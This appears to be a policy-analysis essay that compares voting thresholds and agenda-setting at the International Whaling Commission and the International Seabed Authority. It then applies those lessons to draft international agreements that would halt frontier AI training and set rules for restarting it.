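Most governments had serious misgivings about Ireland's plan, which seemed as unpopular with opponents of whaling as with whaling countries, according to The Irish Times' *Irish seek consensus on whaling plan*. The plan offered opponents of whaling an end to scientific whaling, which Britain supported. In return, it offered whaling countries coastal whaling out to 200 miles, which Britain could not accept (Hansard, 1997).

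The IWC elected Canny as its chair at the end of the Monaco meeting, so the package's sponsor could now call meetings about it. In February 1998, representatives of 17 countries met in Antigua and discussed the plan's five elements one by one. They neither negotiated nor decided anything, according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, *Whaling Sanctuaries*, 1998). Taking the elements separately made it easy for each government to welcome the parts it liked and object to the rest, and the IWC never adopted the plan.

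### More options at every meeting

Another set of talks concerned how to supervise whaling if it resumed. The IWC's scientists had developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, and the Commission endorsed it in 1994. But the scientists could only advise, so their method would have no effect until members agreed on a *revised management scheme*, a set of rules for inspection and compliance, and voted for new catch limits.

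In 2004 the IWC's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a scheme with nine elements. Whaling would restart only in national waters, with international observers and DNA registers to trace the meat. The scheme also included a compliance committee, a formula for sharing costs and a voluntary code for scientific whaling, and it linked agreement on the scheme to the end of the moratorium. A group of 12 governments would draft the legal text on instructions from the wider membership.

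The International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) records that members then met in Borgholm, Sweden, where at least some countries opposed the chair's version of each element. The members decided to ask for more options to be drafted rather than look for compromises. By June 2005, most elements had more options than before.

More governments wanted to vote paragraph by paragraph on a single text than to vote on complete packages, although some warned that the resulting text might contradict itself. Fischer could assemble a package, but he had no way to keep it intact once other governments started to amend it.

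One option, in a paper that Britain presented, would have made any restart temporary by setting quotas for three years at a time, after which they would automatically return to zero. Whaling countries would then have had to win three quarters of the votes again every three years. Norway instead wanted the moratorium to end permanently as soon as members had agreed on a scheme.

The IWC rejected Japan's version of the scheme at its 2005 meeting. In 2007, it recognised that the talks had reached an impasse.

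### The compromise of 2010

The IWC next tried to agree on a package without a vote. Twelve governments, including Japan, Iceland, Australia and Brazil, spent months looking for one that every member could accept. When they failed, they asked the chair, Cristian Maquieira, and vice-chair, Anthony Liverpool, to write one.

The result was the International Whaling Commission's *Proposed Consensus Decision to Improve the Conservation of Whales* (2010). For ten years, governments would suspend scientific whaling and whaling under objection. Countries already whaling could continue under IWC quotas well below their current catches, and no others could start. The package added observers, satellite tracking of ships, a DNA register and a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. The moratorium would formally stay in place.

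Maquieira and Liverpool offered the text as a starting point, and any government could ask for changes. They included example quotas of 400 Antarctic minke whales a year for five seasons and 200 a year for the next five. They expected everyone, including themselves, to dislike the numbers "for one reason or another".

The package also asked members not to use their right to object, because a whaling country could otherwise have accepted its quota and opted out of the inspections. Because of this right, such a bargain needed not only three quarters of the votes but also the consent of Japan, Norway and Iceland to the parts that restricted each of them.

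In June 2010 the members met in Agadir, Morocco, and split into ten negotiating groups. After almost 30 sessions they still disagreed about the moratorium, the number of whales, scientific whaling, sanctuaries and trade, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Chair’s Summary Report for the 62nd Annual and Associated Meetings* (2010). They agreed to pause the talks for a year and never voted on the package.

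MercoPress (2010) reported that Japanese sources mainly blamed a demand by the European Union and a group of Latin American countries that Japan end its Antarctic whaling by a set date. Japan was willing to cut its quota there from 935 whales to 200 over ten years and perhaps discuss a phase-out later. But the package would have expired after the ten years, with every government's legal rights intact, so opponents had no assurance that the quota would ever reach zero.

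The opponents of whaling were divided. The United States, New Zealand and some green groups supported a deal, while Britain, Australia and Latin American countries opposed ending the moratorium, according to the Mail & Guardian. The United States had its own reason to compromise. It needed votes for the quotas that let Inuit communities in Alaska hunt whales, and wanted to avoid a repeat of 2002, when Japan made trouble over those quotas, according to The Independent's *Victory for anti-whaling campaigners*.

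### Japan asks for a lower threshold

Japan wrote the 2018 package itself. *Resolution on Way Forward of the IWC* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2018) combined commercial catch limits for abundant stocks with a new committee and a new voting rule. The committee would consist of governments "committed to promoting sustainable whaling" and would recommend catch limits. The IWC could adopt a change to the Schedule by simple majority if a committee had recommended it by consensus.

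The new rule would have made the committee powerful. Governments that already agreed about whaling could easily reach a consensus, and their proposals would then have needed only half the votes, while a proposal made directly by any other government would still have needed three quarters. The existing Conservation Committee would have had the same privilege, so Japan could argue that both sides would benefit. But because the voting rule is part of the Convention, changing it would also have required a separate diplomatic conference.

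Japan asked for consensus on the whole package and said it did not intend to prolong the discussion. Australia complained that members had received the package only three months before the meeting. India suggested a two-thirds threshold as a compromise. Japan revised the package mainly to tie its two halves together. The resolution needed only a simple majority, but under the revision it would lapse unless the catch limits won three quarters.

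The package lost by 27 votes to 41, with two abstentions. It needed three quarters of the 68 votes, or 51, so 24 of the 41 opponents would have had to change sides.

Japan's package offered its opponents less than the chairs' package had in 2010. It left out the South Atlantic sanctuary, although Cambodia had suggested beforehand that both sides make concessions so that one would get whaling and the other a conservation area. The United States also noted that the proposal did not address whether supervision would be adequate. Japan said it was disappointed that nobody had made a counter-proposal.

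### What the threshold stopped

The 2018 meeting did pass one package on whaling. The United States, Russia, Denmark and St. Vincent and the Grenadines wanted more flexible quotas for indigenous communities that hunt whales for food. They also wanted the quotas to renew automatically every six years if the scientists found no significant change. Several Latin American governments objected to automatic renewal. The sponsors rewrote the proposal overnight to strengthen the Commission's power of review, and it passed by 58 votes to 7, or 89 percent.

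Unlike commercial whaling, these hunts now continue by default from one period to the next unless the scientists see a problem, so their supporters no longer need to win three quarters of the votes each time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) describes the first renewal, which came that year.

The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary had no such luck. It failed in 2018, and failed again in 2024 by 40 votes to 14, as reported by Stanway, in *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting*. These are the results of the five votes on the Schedule:

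| Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1982 | 25 | 7 | 78% | 24 | Passed |
| Indigenous quotas, 2018 | 58 | 7 | 89% | 49 | Passed |
| Sanctuary, 2018 | 39 | 25 | 61% | 48 | Failed |
| Japan's package, 2018 | 27 | 41 | 40% | 51 | Failed |
| Sanctuary, 2024 | 40 | 14 | 74% | 41 | Failed |

If the same governments had cast the same votes, a lower threshold would have helped Japan's opponents but not Japan. Japan's package would have failed even under a simple majority. The sanctuary would have passed in 2024 under India's two-thirds rule and both times under a simple majority.

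In 2006, by contrast, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to Herro, in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. The declaration wasn't binding, and ending the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so the three-quarters threshold may have saved the moratorium that year. But a government could support a general declaration without agreeing to any particular quota, and Japan's proposals for a coastal hunt and for abolishing the Southern Ocean sanctuary failed at the same meeting.

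### Why new members helped both sides block

Any country can join the IWC. In 1982, 37 governments voted or abstained on the moratorium, and by 2018 the Commission had 89 members. Both camps have encouraged friendly countries to join. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, linked the 2018 West African votes against the sanctuary to Japan's ["multi-year global outreach campaign"]. Those governments may also have had their own reasons, such as an interest in fishing.

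Under a three-quarters rule, recruiting allies helps a country block proposals much more than pass them, because each no vote offsets three yes votes. Japan would have needed 123 yes votes, more than the IWC has members, to pass its 2018 package against 41 opponents. It needed only 14 no votes to block a sanctuary proposal that had 39 supporters.

Sixteen members had also lost their voting rights before the 2018 meeting because of unpaid contributions. Even if all 16 had voted for Japan's package, it would have had 43 votes out of 84, or 51 percent.

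### Was any package acceptable?

The voting rule may have been irrelevant, because the opponents might have rejected any package that allowed commercial whaling, and some certainly would have. Evidence given to the Parliament of Australia at the time of the Irish plan describes a government strategy of opposing commercial whaling in any form. In 2014 Japan asked the governments that had voted against its coastal hunt to explain their legal or scientific concerns. By Japan's account, most of them just restated their support for the moratorium.

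But this was not true of every opponent. The United States and New Zealand were willing to accept limited commercial whaling in 2010 in return for smaller catches and tighter control. The vote on indigenous hunting shows that many governments opposed to commercial whaling could accept killing whales for other purposes. The European and Latin American demand in 2010 is harder to interpret. It could have been a condition for agreeing to ten years of whaling, or a polite way to refuse, since a package that ends in a phase-out would hardly restart whaling.

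Because a package needed three quarters of the votes, 18 opponents were enough to block one when 68 votes were cast, as in 2018. The 11 countries of the Latin American group could have blocked one with seven others. A chair could therefore satisfy the United States, New Zealand and the whaling countries and still fail. Under a simple majority, the chair would have needed to win over far fewer governments, and in 2006 the right package might have been enough.

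The evidence from 2010 is limited because nobody counted the votes. The chairs had aimed for consensus, so one determined government could have stopped the package even if three quarters had supported it. The record does show that control of the drafting gave little power on its own. Canny, Fischer, Maquieira and Liverpool could all decide what to bundle, but none of them found a package that could get past a blocking quarter. An eager agenda setter has an advantage in the Oregon model because voters dislike the default, whereas a large minority here liked the default, which was the moratorium.

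### Japan leaves

Japan withdrew from the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, as the Europeans and Latin Americans had demanded in 2010. Each side got something it had wanted from a package, but without the inspections and quotas that a package would have brought, and the IWC no longer had any say over Japan's catch.

When Japan left, supporters of whaling also lost their leading vote inside the Commission. Antigua and Barbuda took up the cause with resolutions in 2022, 2024 and 2026 (Gilkes, 2026, *Whose Whales?*). Its draft for the latest meeting, held in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, called for talks on the "sustainable use" of whales and set out a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew the draft on the last day (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive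 commercial whaling*). The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary, like earlier versions, fell short of the majority it needed (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *Walschutzgebiet im Südatlantik scheitert erneut an Blockade*). The moratorium is now 40 years old, and the IWC still has 89 members.

A state that could not win a vote to end an AI halt might leave too. It could then resume training without anyone else's vote and with no compute limit or safety conditions. This would matter more than it did for whaling, because Japan's coastal hunt mainly affects the whales near Japan, whereas a powerful AI system trained in one country could affect every other. Members that held a blocking quarter would therefore have to compare a proposed package both with the halt and with what might happen if the states they blocked left.

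## Deep-sea mining: when an expert body's recommendation stands unless states reject it

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Once its expert body has recommended a mine, the mine goes ahead unless the governments that object win two thirds of the votes. At the whaling commission, by contrast, the governments that want to end the ban are the ones that need a large majority, three quarters of the votes.

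The Authority is based in Jamaica and has 172 members, all parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In March 2026 it had 21 exploration contracts in force, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The main attraction is nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. But *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) noted in October that no contractor could move on to commercial mining in the usual way, because the members had still not adopted regulations for it. The lack of regulations therefore amounts to something close to a halt on mining the international seabed, although the members never voted for one.

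### Two routes through the Council

A company that wants to mine submits a plan of work to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission. The Commission's 41 members are specialists in subjects such as mineral processing, oceanology and law. Governments nominate them, and the Authority's Council elects them. The Commission can recommend a plan by simple majority. The Council, which has 36 member states, then decides.

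The voting rule comes from a 1994 agreement that revised the Convention's mining provisions to meet objections from developed countries. The text is in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025). The Council "shall approve" a plan that the Commission recommends unless two thirds of the members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

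The Council has four chambers. Three have only four states each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the same minerals from land. The fourth is made up of the developing countries among the other 24 members.

If the Commission recommends against a plan, or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it under its ordinary rule. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, approval takes two thirds of the votes, and a majority against in any one chamber is enough to block it. These are the results for various splits when all 36 members vote:

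| For the mine | Against | If the Commission recommends it | If the Commission does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, both in the same four-state chamber | 34 | Approved | Rejected |
| 12, a minority in every chamber | 24 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 13 | 23 | Approved | Rejected |
| 18 | 18 | Approved | Rejected |
| 23 | 13 | Approved | Rejected |
| 24, with no chamber opposed | 12 | Approved | Approved |
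| 33 | 3, all in the same four-state chamber | Approved | Rejected |

When between 13 and 23 members support a mine, the Commission's recommendation always decides the result. Because of the chambers, it can also decide the result when the mine has far fewer supporters. Two investor states could open a recommended mine against the wishes of the other 34 members, because their chamber would split two-two, short of the majority needed for rejection.

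In 2027, for example, France and Germany, which both support a pause on mining, will hold two of the four seats in the investor chamber. To reject a recommended plan, they would need a third vote in that chamber, perhaps South Korea's, at least 24 votes in the whole Council, and majorities in the other three chambers.

Delay also has opposite effects at the two stages. If the Commission makes no recommendation, the company needs the votes of two thirds of the Council, whereas a recommended plan is approved automatically if the Council doesn't decide within 60 days. The Council may extend that deadline, but the 1994 agreement does not specify how many votes that takes. When members disagree about which majority applies to a question, the Convention requires the higher one.

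### The case for trusting the experts

The rule is easier to defend if states have already agreed on the conditions for mining. The Commission may judge a plan only on grounds listed in the Convention, so its job is to check whether the company meets the conditions. The rule would then give a company that has spent years exploring some protection from governments that want to refuse it for other reasons. Countries that export nickel from mines on land, for example, have a commercial interest in keeping competitors out.

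Under the original 1982 text, the Council could reject a recommended plan only by consensus, not counting the states that were applying or sponsoring the applicant, so one other supporter was enough to save it. Approving a plan the Commission had not recommended required three quarters of the votes. The 1994 agreement made it easier both to reject a recommended plan and to approve one without a recommendation.

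The Commission has to report differences of opinion to the Council where necessary, but the Council needs the same number of votes to overturn a recommendation however closely the experts are divided. If all 41 Commission members vote, a 21–20 majority can produce a recommendation that 23 of the 36 Council states are unable to overturn. The Council could later suspend a mine by emergency order to prevent serious environmental harm, but that would take the ordinary two-thirds majority, with no chamber opposed, so the mine's opponents would again have to find the votes.

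### What two thirds would mean for a compute limit

The same choice would arise if an expert panel proposed restarting AI training. In the earlier example of a vote on compute alone, the halt is at 0, the states' ideal limits are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each point doubles the permitted compute. Suppose the panel wants as much compute as possible and recommends a limit of *x*, which states can only accept or reject.

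If the panel needs a share *q* of the votes for approval, the highest limit it can get is 20(1 − *q*), as before. The states that prefer the halt make up *x*/20 of the council, so if the recommendation stands unless a share *q* votes against it, the panel can get anything below 20*q*:

| Threshold | Highest limit if it applies to approval | Highest limit if it applies to rejection |
|---|---|---|
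| 50% | 10 (1,024 times the halt's limit) | Just under 10 |
| 66.7% | 6.7 (102 times) | Just under 13.3 (about 10,000 times) |
| 75% | 5 (32 times) | Just under 15 (about 33,000 times) |

Requiring a two-thirds vote to approve a restart helps keep the halt in place, but requiring two thirds to reject one makes the halt easier to end. If rejection takes two thirds, the panel can get a limit adopted that is higher than any state wants. Cautious governments would then do better if a simple majority could reject the panel's recommendation, and a three-quarters threshold would leave them worse off.

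These figures assume an extreme panel. A panel that had to apply fixed safety criteria, as the Commission has to apply the Convention's, might never recommend such a limit. Still, in any halt agreement that gives a technical body a say in the restart, a government that asked for a two-thirds rule without checking what the rule applied to could get the opposite of what it wanted.

If a panel with the Seabed Authority's powers refused to recommend a restart, two thirds of the states could still approve one, provided that somebody had submitted a plan. The panel would therefore have less power to block a proposal than an Oregon school board, which could do so by declining to hold a vote.

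### Writing the mining code

The Authority's members have been trying for years to finish a mining code, the rules under which the Commission would judge plans. The Council has to adopt the code by consensus, which the Convention defines as the absence of any formal objection, so any one of the Council's 36 states can block it. One state alone could not block a mine that the Commission had recommended. If the Council's president expects an objection to the code, a conciliation committee of up to nine members has 14 days to find a text that everyone can accept. Once the Council adopts the code, it applies provisionally, but the Assembly, to which all the Authority's members belong, still has to approve it.

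Governments are negotiating the code as a single package. *Highlights and images for 12 July 2023* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023) reports that the Fijian diplomat who led the talks on environmental protection reminded them that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". This principle protects bargains across issues, such as lower royalties in return for stricter inspection, but it also lets one unresolved issue hold up the rest.

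In July 2025 the Council finished a line-by-line reading of the draft mining code's 107 regulations but was still far from agreement, Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*. The meetings ended without a code or a deadline for one, according to Seas At Risk's *Global deep sea mining talks yield mixed verdict*. A year later members were working on a third version. They still disagreed about who would be liable for damage and whether anyone knew enough to put a price on harm to deep-sea ecosystems. They asked the Authority's secretariat to draft a roadmap for their meeting in March 2027.

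Cautious governments have much more power now than they will once the code is in force. Until then, a single Council member can insist on a stricter safeguard, but afterwards it would need at least 23 others to help it reject a recommended mine. Tightening the code would not be easy either, because amendments also need consensus.

### Nauru's deadline

A veto over the mining code protects the seabed only if mining can't go ahead without a code, and a clause in the 1994 agreement casts doubt on this. A state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan, relying on the Convention and whatever rules exist.

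Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked this clause in 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without a code, and the Council did not close what the conservation group OceanCare called a legal loophole. The clause does not mention a vote, and it is unclear whether the Council could consider an application and then refuse it.

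The clause gives supporters of mining a threat much like the one that Oregon school boards had. A government that objects to a weak code must consider that mining might go ahead with no code at all. So far the threat has not been enough to get a code adopted. In July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Nauru complained that after five years there was still no clear date for adopting the regulations. Uganda said the rules were meant to make mining possible, not to put it off indefinitely. Greece answered such complaints by saying that the work was not a race against time.

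### A week spent on the agenda

By the end of that meeting, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The Assembly looks like a better place for them than the Council, because every member has a vote there and it can set the Authority's general policies under the Convention. But they first had to get the subject onto the Assembly's agenda.

In 2022 Chile asked the Assembly to discuss the two-year clause, which it called an elephant in the room, according to Scoop's *Countries Issue Desperate Call To Discuss Deep-sea Mining Deadline*. In 2023 Chile, Costa Rica, France, Palau and Vanuatu proposed an agenda item on a general policy for protecting the marine environment, which would include the effects of the clause. Germany proposed another on the terms of a periodic review of how the whole system was working.

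China objected on the opening day. Its delegate called both items "not suitable" for the Assembly, according to Mongabay's *Deep sea mining meetings conclude after stalemate on key agenda items* (2023). Delegates spent the five-day session in informal talks about whether to include them on the agenda. On the fourth day, the Assembly's president, Fanday Turay of Sierra Leone, warned that everyone stood to lose if they decided nothing, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 27 July 2023* (2023). On the last day, China suggested using the little time left to adopt the original agenda unconditionally (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023).

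The Assembly adopted its agenda without the items on the periodic review and the general policy. In return, members put the periodic review on the agenda for 2024, and the Assembly's rules allowed the sponsors of the general policy to submit their item again for that session, according to a statement from the International Seabed Authority (2023).

Chinese experts rejected the claim that China had blocked the talks. They told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the items broke procedural rules and that South Korea and Norway had opposed them too. China was the most vocal opponent, but the practice of settling the agenda by consensus made a few objections so effective.

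The Convention allows votes in the Assembly once all efforts at consensus have failed. Procedural questions need a simple majority, and substantive questions need two thirds. If members disagree about which kind a question is, it counts as substantive unless two thirds decide otherwise. Opponents of an agenda item could therefore raise the threshold by arguing that the item is substantive.

Whether adding an item to the agenda counts as procedure or substance could decide if a pause is discussed at all. In July 2026, 85 member states took part in the Assembly. If all of them had voted, a question of procedure would have needed 43 votes and a question of substance 57. The 46 countries that support a pause, if all had been present, could have put it on the agenda by themselves only if that counted as procedure. They would still have been 11 votes short of adopting it. Other governments might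 have voted to discuss a pause without wanting one.

Even 57 votes might not have been enough to impose a pause. On matters that the Council can also decide, the Assembly has to act on the Council's recommendation, and if it disagrees, it can only send the recommendation back. Opponents of a pause can use this rule to argue that the Assembly may not impose one on its own.

### On the agenda, but no decision

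Since 2023 the main obstacle has shifted from getting an item discussed to reaching a decision on it. The Assembly discussed the general policy in 2024 and 2025 without agreeing on it. Members disagreed about whether the Assembly was the right body and whether existing rules were adequate.

The periodic review has also stalled, although the Convention requires one every five years and the last was about a decade ago. In 2026 the African Group, Germany, Brazil, Britain and many others wanted to begin one. China, Japan, India and Russia replied that it would take time and money away from the mining code. Members had disagreed over earlier draft decisions, so the Assembly's president had not prepared a new one, and the Assembly postponed the matter until 2027.

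In the same session, Vanuatu secured an agenda item on whether scientists know enough for governments to make informed decisions on mining. Delegates discussed it all week without reaching consensus. Vanuatu still did better than with its 2023 proposal, because the talks covered the science itself and will continue.

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, can raise a subject more easily, because the Assembly's rules put any item she considers necessary on the provisional agenda. In 2026 she used this power to propose asking an international tribunal for a legal opinion on rights over the seabed and its minerals. Singapore complained that the documents had come too late, and several governments said that members should lead the process. Members agreed only to keep working on possible questions for the tribunal. Carvalho could put the subject on the agenda, but under consensus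 she could not force a decision on it.

### The United States acts alone

The United States has never joined the Convention, partly because of its mining provisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA finalizes changes to deep seabed mining regulations*. A 1980 US law allows American companies to mine in international waters with a permit from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In March 2025 The Metals Company said its American subsidiary would apply under that law, and in April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such applications. A January 2026 rule merged the reviews for exploration and commercial mining, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026).

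The company's subsidiaries already explore many of the areas in the application under contracts with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the subsidiaries were still meeting their obligations. Two of them, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, responded by suing the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious proceedings to reach the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. In July 2026 the judges ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions to the companies, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

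NOAA certified the American subsidiary's exploration application, an early step towards a licence, and conservation groups sued on 30 September (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The leases the US auctioned in November (Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026) are a separate matter because they are off American Samoa, in US waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

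American officials argue that the Convention's mining rules are a contract among its parties and that other states remain free to mine the high seas. Many of the Authority's members consider such mining illegal. Mathlouthi takes a middle position on pollution, arguing that duties to prevent harm and assess environmental impacts bind the United States even though it is not a party to the Convention. Sediment that mining stirs up can drift beyond the licensed area.

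The Authority's slow progress on the code, which some observers blame for the challenge from outside, can't be the whole explanation, because the United States was already outside the Convention and also wants a supply of critical minerals that does not depend on rivals. The United States could have had considerable power as a member. In July 2026 the Assembly elected Italy to a seat in the four-state chamber of large consumers and importers, on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined. With one ally in that chamber, the United States could then prevent states from rejecting any mine that the Commission recommended.

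## What draft AI halt agreements say about who may propose a restart

The seabed treaty specifies who can recommend a mine and how many votes it takes to stop one. Researchers have written similar rules for AI in two full draft agreements and one shorter proposal. No government has adopted any of the three.

The earliest draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an international agency with a 15-member council. In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a version led by the United States and China. Both drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴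 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumed that China and the members of NATO had signed an agreement with a similar compute limit, and asked how the limit should end.

| | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others | The parties, or possibly a chosen subset |
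| Who proposes easing the limit | The head of the secretariat | The head of the technical body | A new organisation, which proposes conditions |
| Votes needed | A majority of those voting, if there is no consensus after 24 hours | No veto from either state | Agreement of the parties |
| Exceptions for particular uses | Two thirds of the council | The technical body grants them, subject to veto | – |
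| Urgent changes | The head acts alone for thirty days | The same | – |
| Amending the agreement | Any party proposes, a third must support considering it, and none may vote against | The council proposes and adopts by consensus; others may only recommend | – |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years |
| If nobody agrees | The halt stays | The halt stays | The limits end, unless the parties agree to two more years |
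| Notice to leave | 12 months | 12 months | 4 months |

### One official drafts, fifteen states accept or reject

In the treaty with the 15-member council, once the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, has proposed a new compute limit, council members have 24 hours to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, and the change passes only if a majority of those voting supports it. The clause includes no step for amending the proposal, so this is in effect a closed rule. The 24-hour limit is also very short. By comparison, Australia complained at the whaling commission that it had had only three months to study Japan's package.

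The Director-General can also propose new verification methods and changes to which research is banned and what size of chip cluster needs monitoring. The treaty doesn't stop the Director-General from combining these in one proposal or choosing when to make it. One official could therefore decide the compute, conditions and timing in a proposed resumption package.

When packages vary along three dimensions, a 15-member council must require at least 12 votes to guarantee that some package cannot be beaten by any other. This council requires only eight, so a majority might prefer another package to whichever one is in force, but it could adopt that package only if the Director-General agreed to propose it.

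On compute alone, a Director-General eager to raise the limit could increase it almost a hundredfold, to nearly 10²⁶ FLOP, when facing the 15 states in the earlier example.

The quorum rule gives cautious states a way to resist. Two thirds of the council, or ten members, must be present, so six states can prevent a vote by staying away. In the example, at least six states would prefer the halt to any limit more than nine times the existing one. If they were willing to walk out, the Director-General could get at most a limit nine times the existing one, which is also the most a ten-vote threshold would allow. But a walkout would also prevent the council from approving an inspection of a suspicious site.

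A cautious Director-General could make no proposal. Eight or nine states that wanted a restart could not overcome this, because recalling the Director-General or appointing a new one requires two thirds of the council. The conference of all parties sets overall policy and could press for a restart, but under the treaty the secretariat drafts new limits. When the Director-General's four-year term ends, six states could again block any candidate they considered too eager to restart training.

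Any party can also propose a higher limit as an amendment to the treaty. If 191 countries joined, as many as have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 64 would have to support considering the amendment, and a single vote against would defeat it. If the council recommends the amendment, the parties count as having approved it unless one of them rejects it within 90 days, so its supporters would not have to collect 191 acceptances.

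### Easier to raise the limit than to grant an exception

The council can let particular activities, such as medical research, exceed the compute limit if the Director-General considers them safe. Two thirds of the council must vote for such an exception, but a majority is enough to raise the limit for everyone. If nine of the 15 members wanted to allow a medical model that needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they could not grant it an exception, but they could raise the general limit to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the Director-General proposed it.

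A higher threshold for exceptions makes some sense, because exceptions can work as side payments. An exception for self-driving cars, for example, would mainly help countries that make cars, and a Director-General could offer it in exchange for votes on a larger package. But a two-thirds threshold may not do much to prevent such deals. In the earlier model of side payments, an agenda setter needed three rounds to get its favourite package through a 15-member council, whether the package required eight votes or ten.

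Ending the ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would need an amendment, as would any fundamental change to an article's purpose. It is less clear how far the compute limit could rise without one. Tripling it looks like a technical change, but a thousandfold rise might defeat the purpose of having a limit. The council handles disputes about the treaty, normally by majority vote, so the states that voted for a large rise could probably also rule that it was technical.

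### Two states with a veto each

Scher and colleagues kept the post of Director-General but gave it much less power. The Director-General heads a technical body that proposes changes to the compute limit and the verification rules. The United States and China can each veto its decisions, and the council can take its own actions only by consensus.

Suppose one state wants the compute limit to double twice and the other wants it to double six times. Of any two limits, each state prefers the one fewer doublings from its favourite. Both therefore prefer any higher limit short of four doublings, or 16 times the existing limit, to the halt. An eager Director-General could get both states to accept a limit just below that point, while a cautious one could propose a single doubling, which both would also accept.

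Taking that small step first would limit what an eager successor could do. With one doubling already in force, the more cautious state would refuse anything above three doublings. If that state's first choice were the halt itself, no Director-General could get any increase approved.

Revising the package repeatedly would not help the Director-General, since each state has a veto. The Director-General also cannot win one state's vote at the other's expense, or keep a restart off the ballot if both states want one, since they can amend the agreement themselves. The official who answers to a 15-member council therefore has considerably more power to push through or prevent a restart than the official who answers to two states.

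Recalling the Director-General also requires consensus, so if the two states disagree, the Director-General stays until the end of the term. Either state could block the recall of a Director-General whose proposals it liked. But the other state could veto those proposals, so the first state would gain little beyond influence over their timing and wording.

The United States and China can change the agreement for everyone if they both agree. Other countries have no vote. They can recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt, and they can attend a review conference every three years. The council may admit more members, each with a veto, although MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says the council might never have more than two.

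A restart might also need no vote. One article lets the technical body change definitions and methods subject to the council's veto, which suggests that a new compute limit would stand unless the council objects. A government that did not want to be seen approving a restart could then allow one by staying silent.

### When doing nothing loosens the limit

In both drafts, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit stays in force until somebody changes it, but developers may become able to train more capable models within it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a 10²⁴ FLOP run would produce a model as capable as one that had previously needed 27 times as much compute.

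The drafts also ban much of the research behind this trend, so progress under a halt should be slower. But if the bans worked imperfectly, the compute limit would have to keep falling to hold capability steady. The state more eager to resume training could veto every reduction, so the veto that prevents a sudden restart could also allow a gradual one. The Director-General of the 15-member agency could cause the same gradual restart by never proposing a lower limit.

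### Could the thirty-day power loosen the limit?

Both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the compute limit, the size of monitored chip clusters, or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. A change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The obvious use is to tighten the rules after an alarming discovery. Scher and colleagues seem to have had tightening in mind, since they worry in their commentary about overzealous officials imposing misguided restrictions. They also describe the agreement as resistant to short-term pressure to relax its limits, because relaxing them would require consensus. The first article obliges parties not to permit work that materially advances towards superintelligence.

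Yet the clause refers to "changes", and raising the limit is a change. A Director-General could argue that keeping the limit was the greater security risk, for example because a country outside the agreement was about to train a powerful model and members needed a better one to defend their computer networks. That argument would be weakest for a very large increase, but still hard to dismiss outright.

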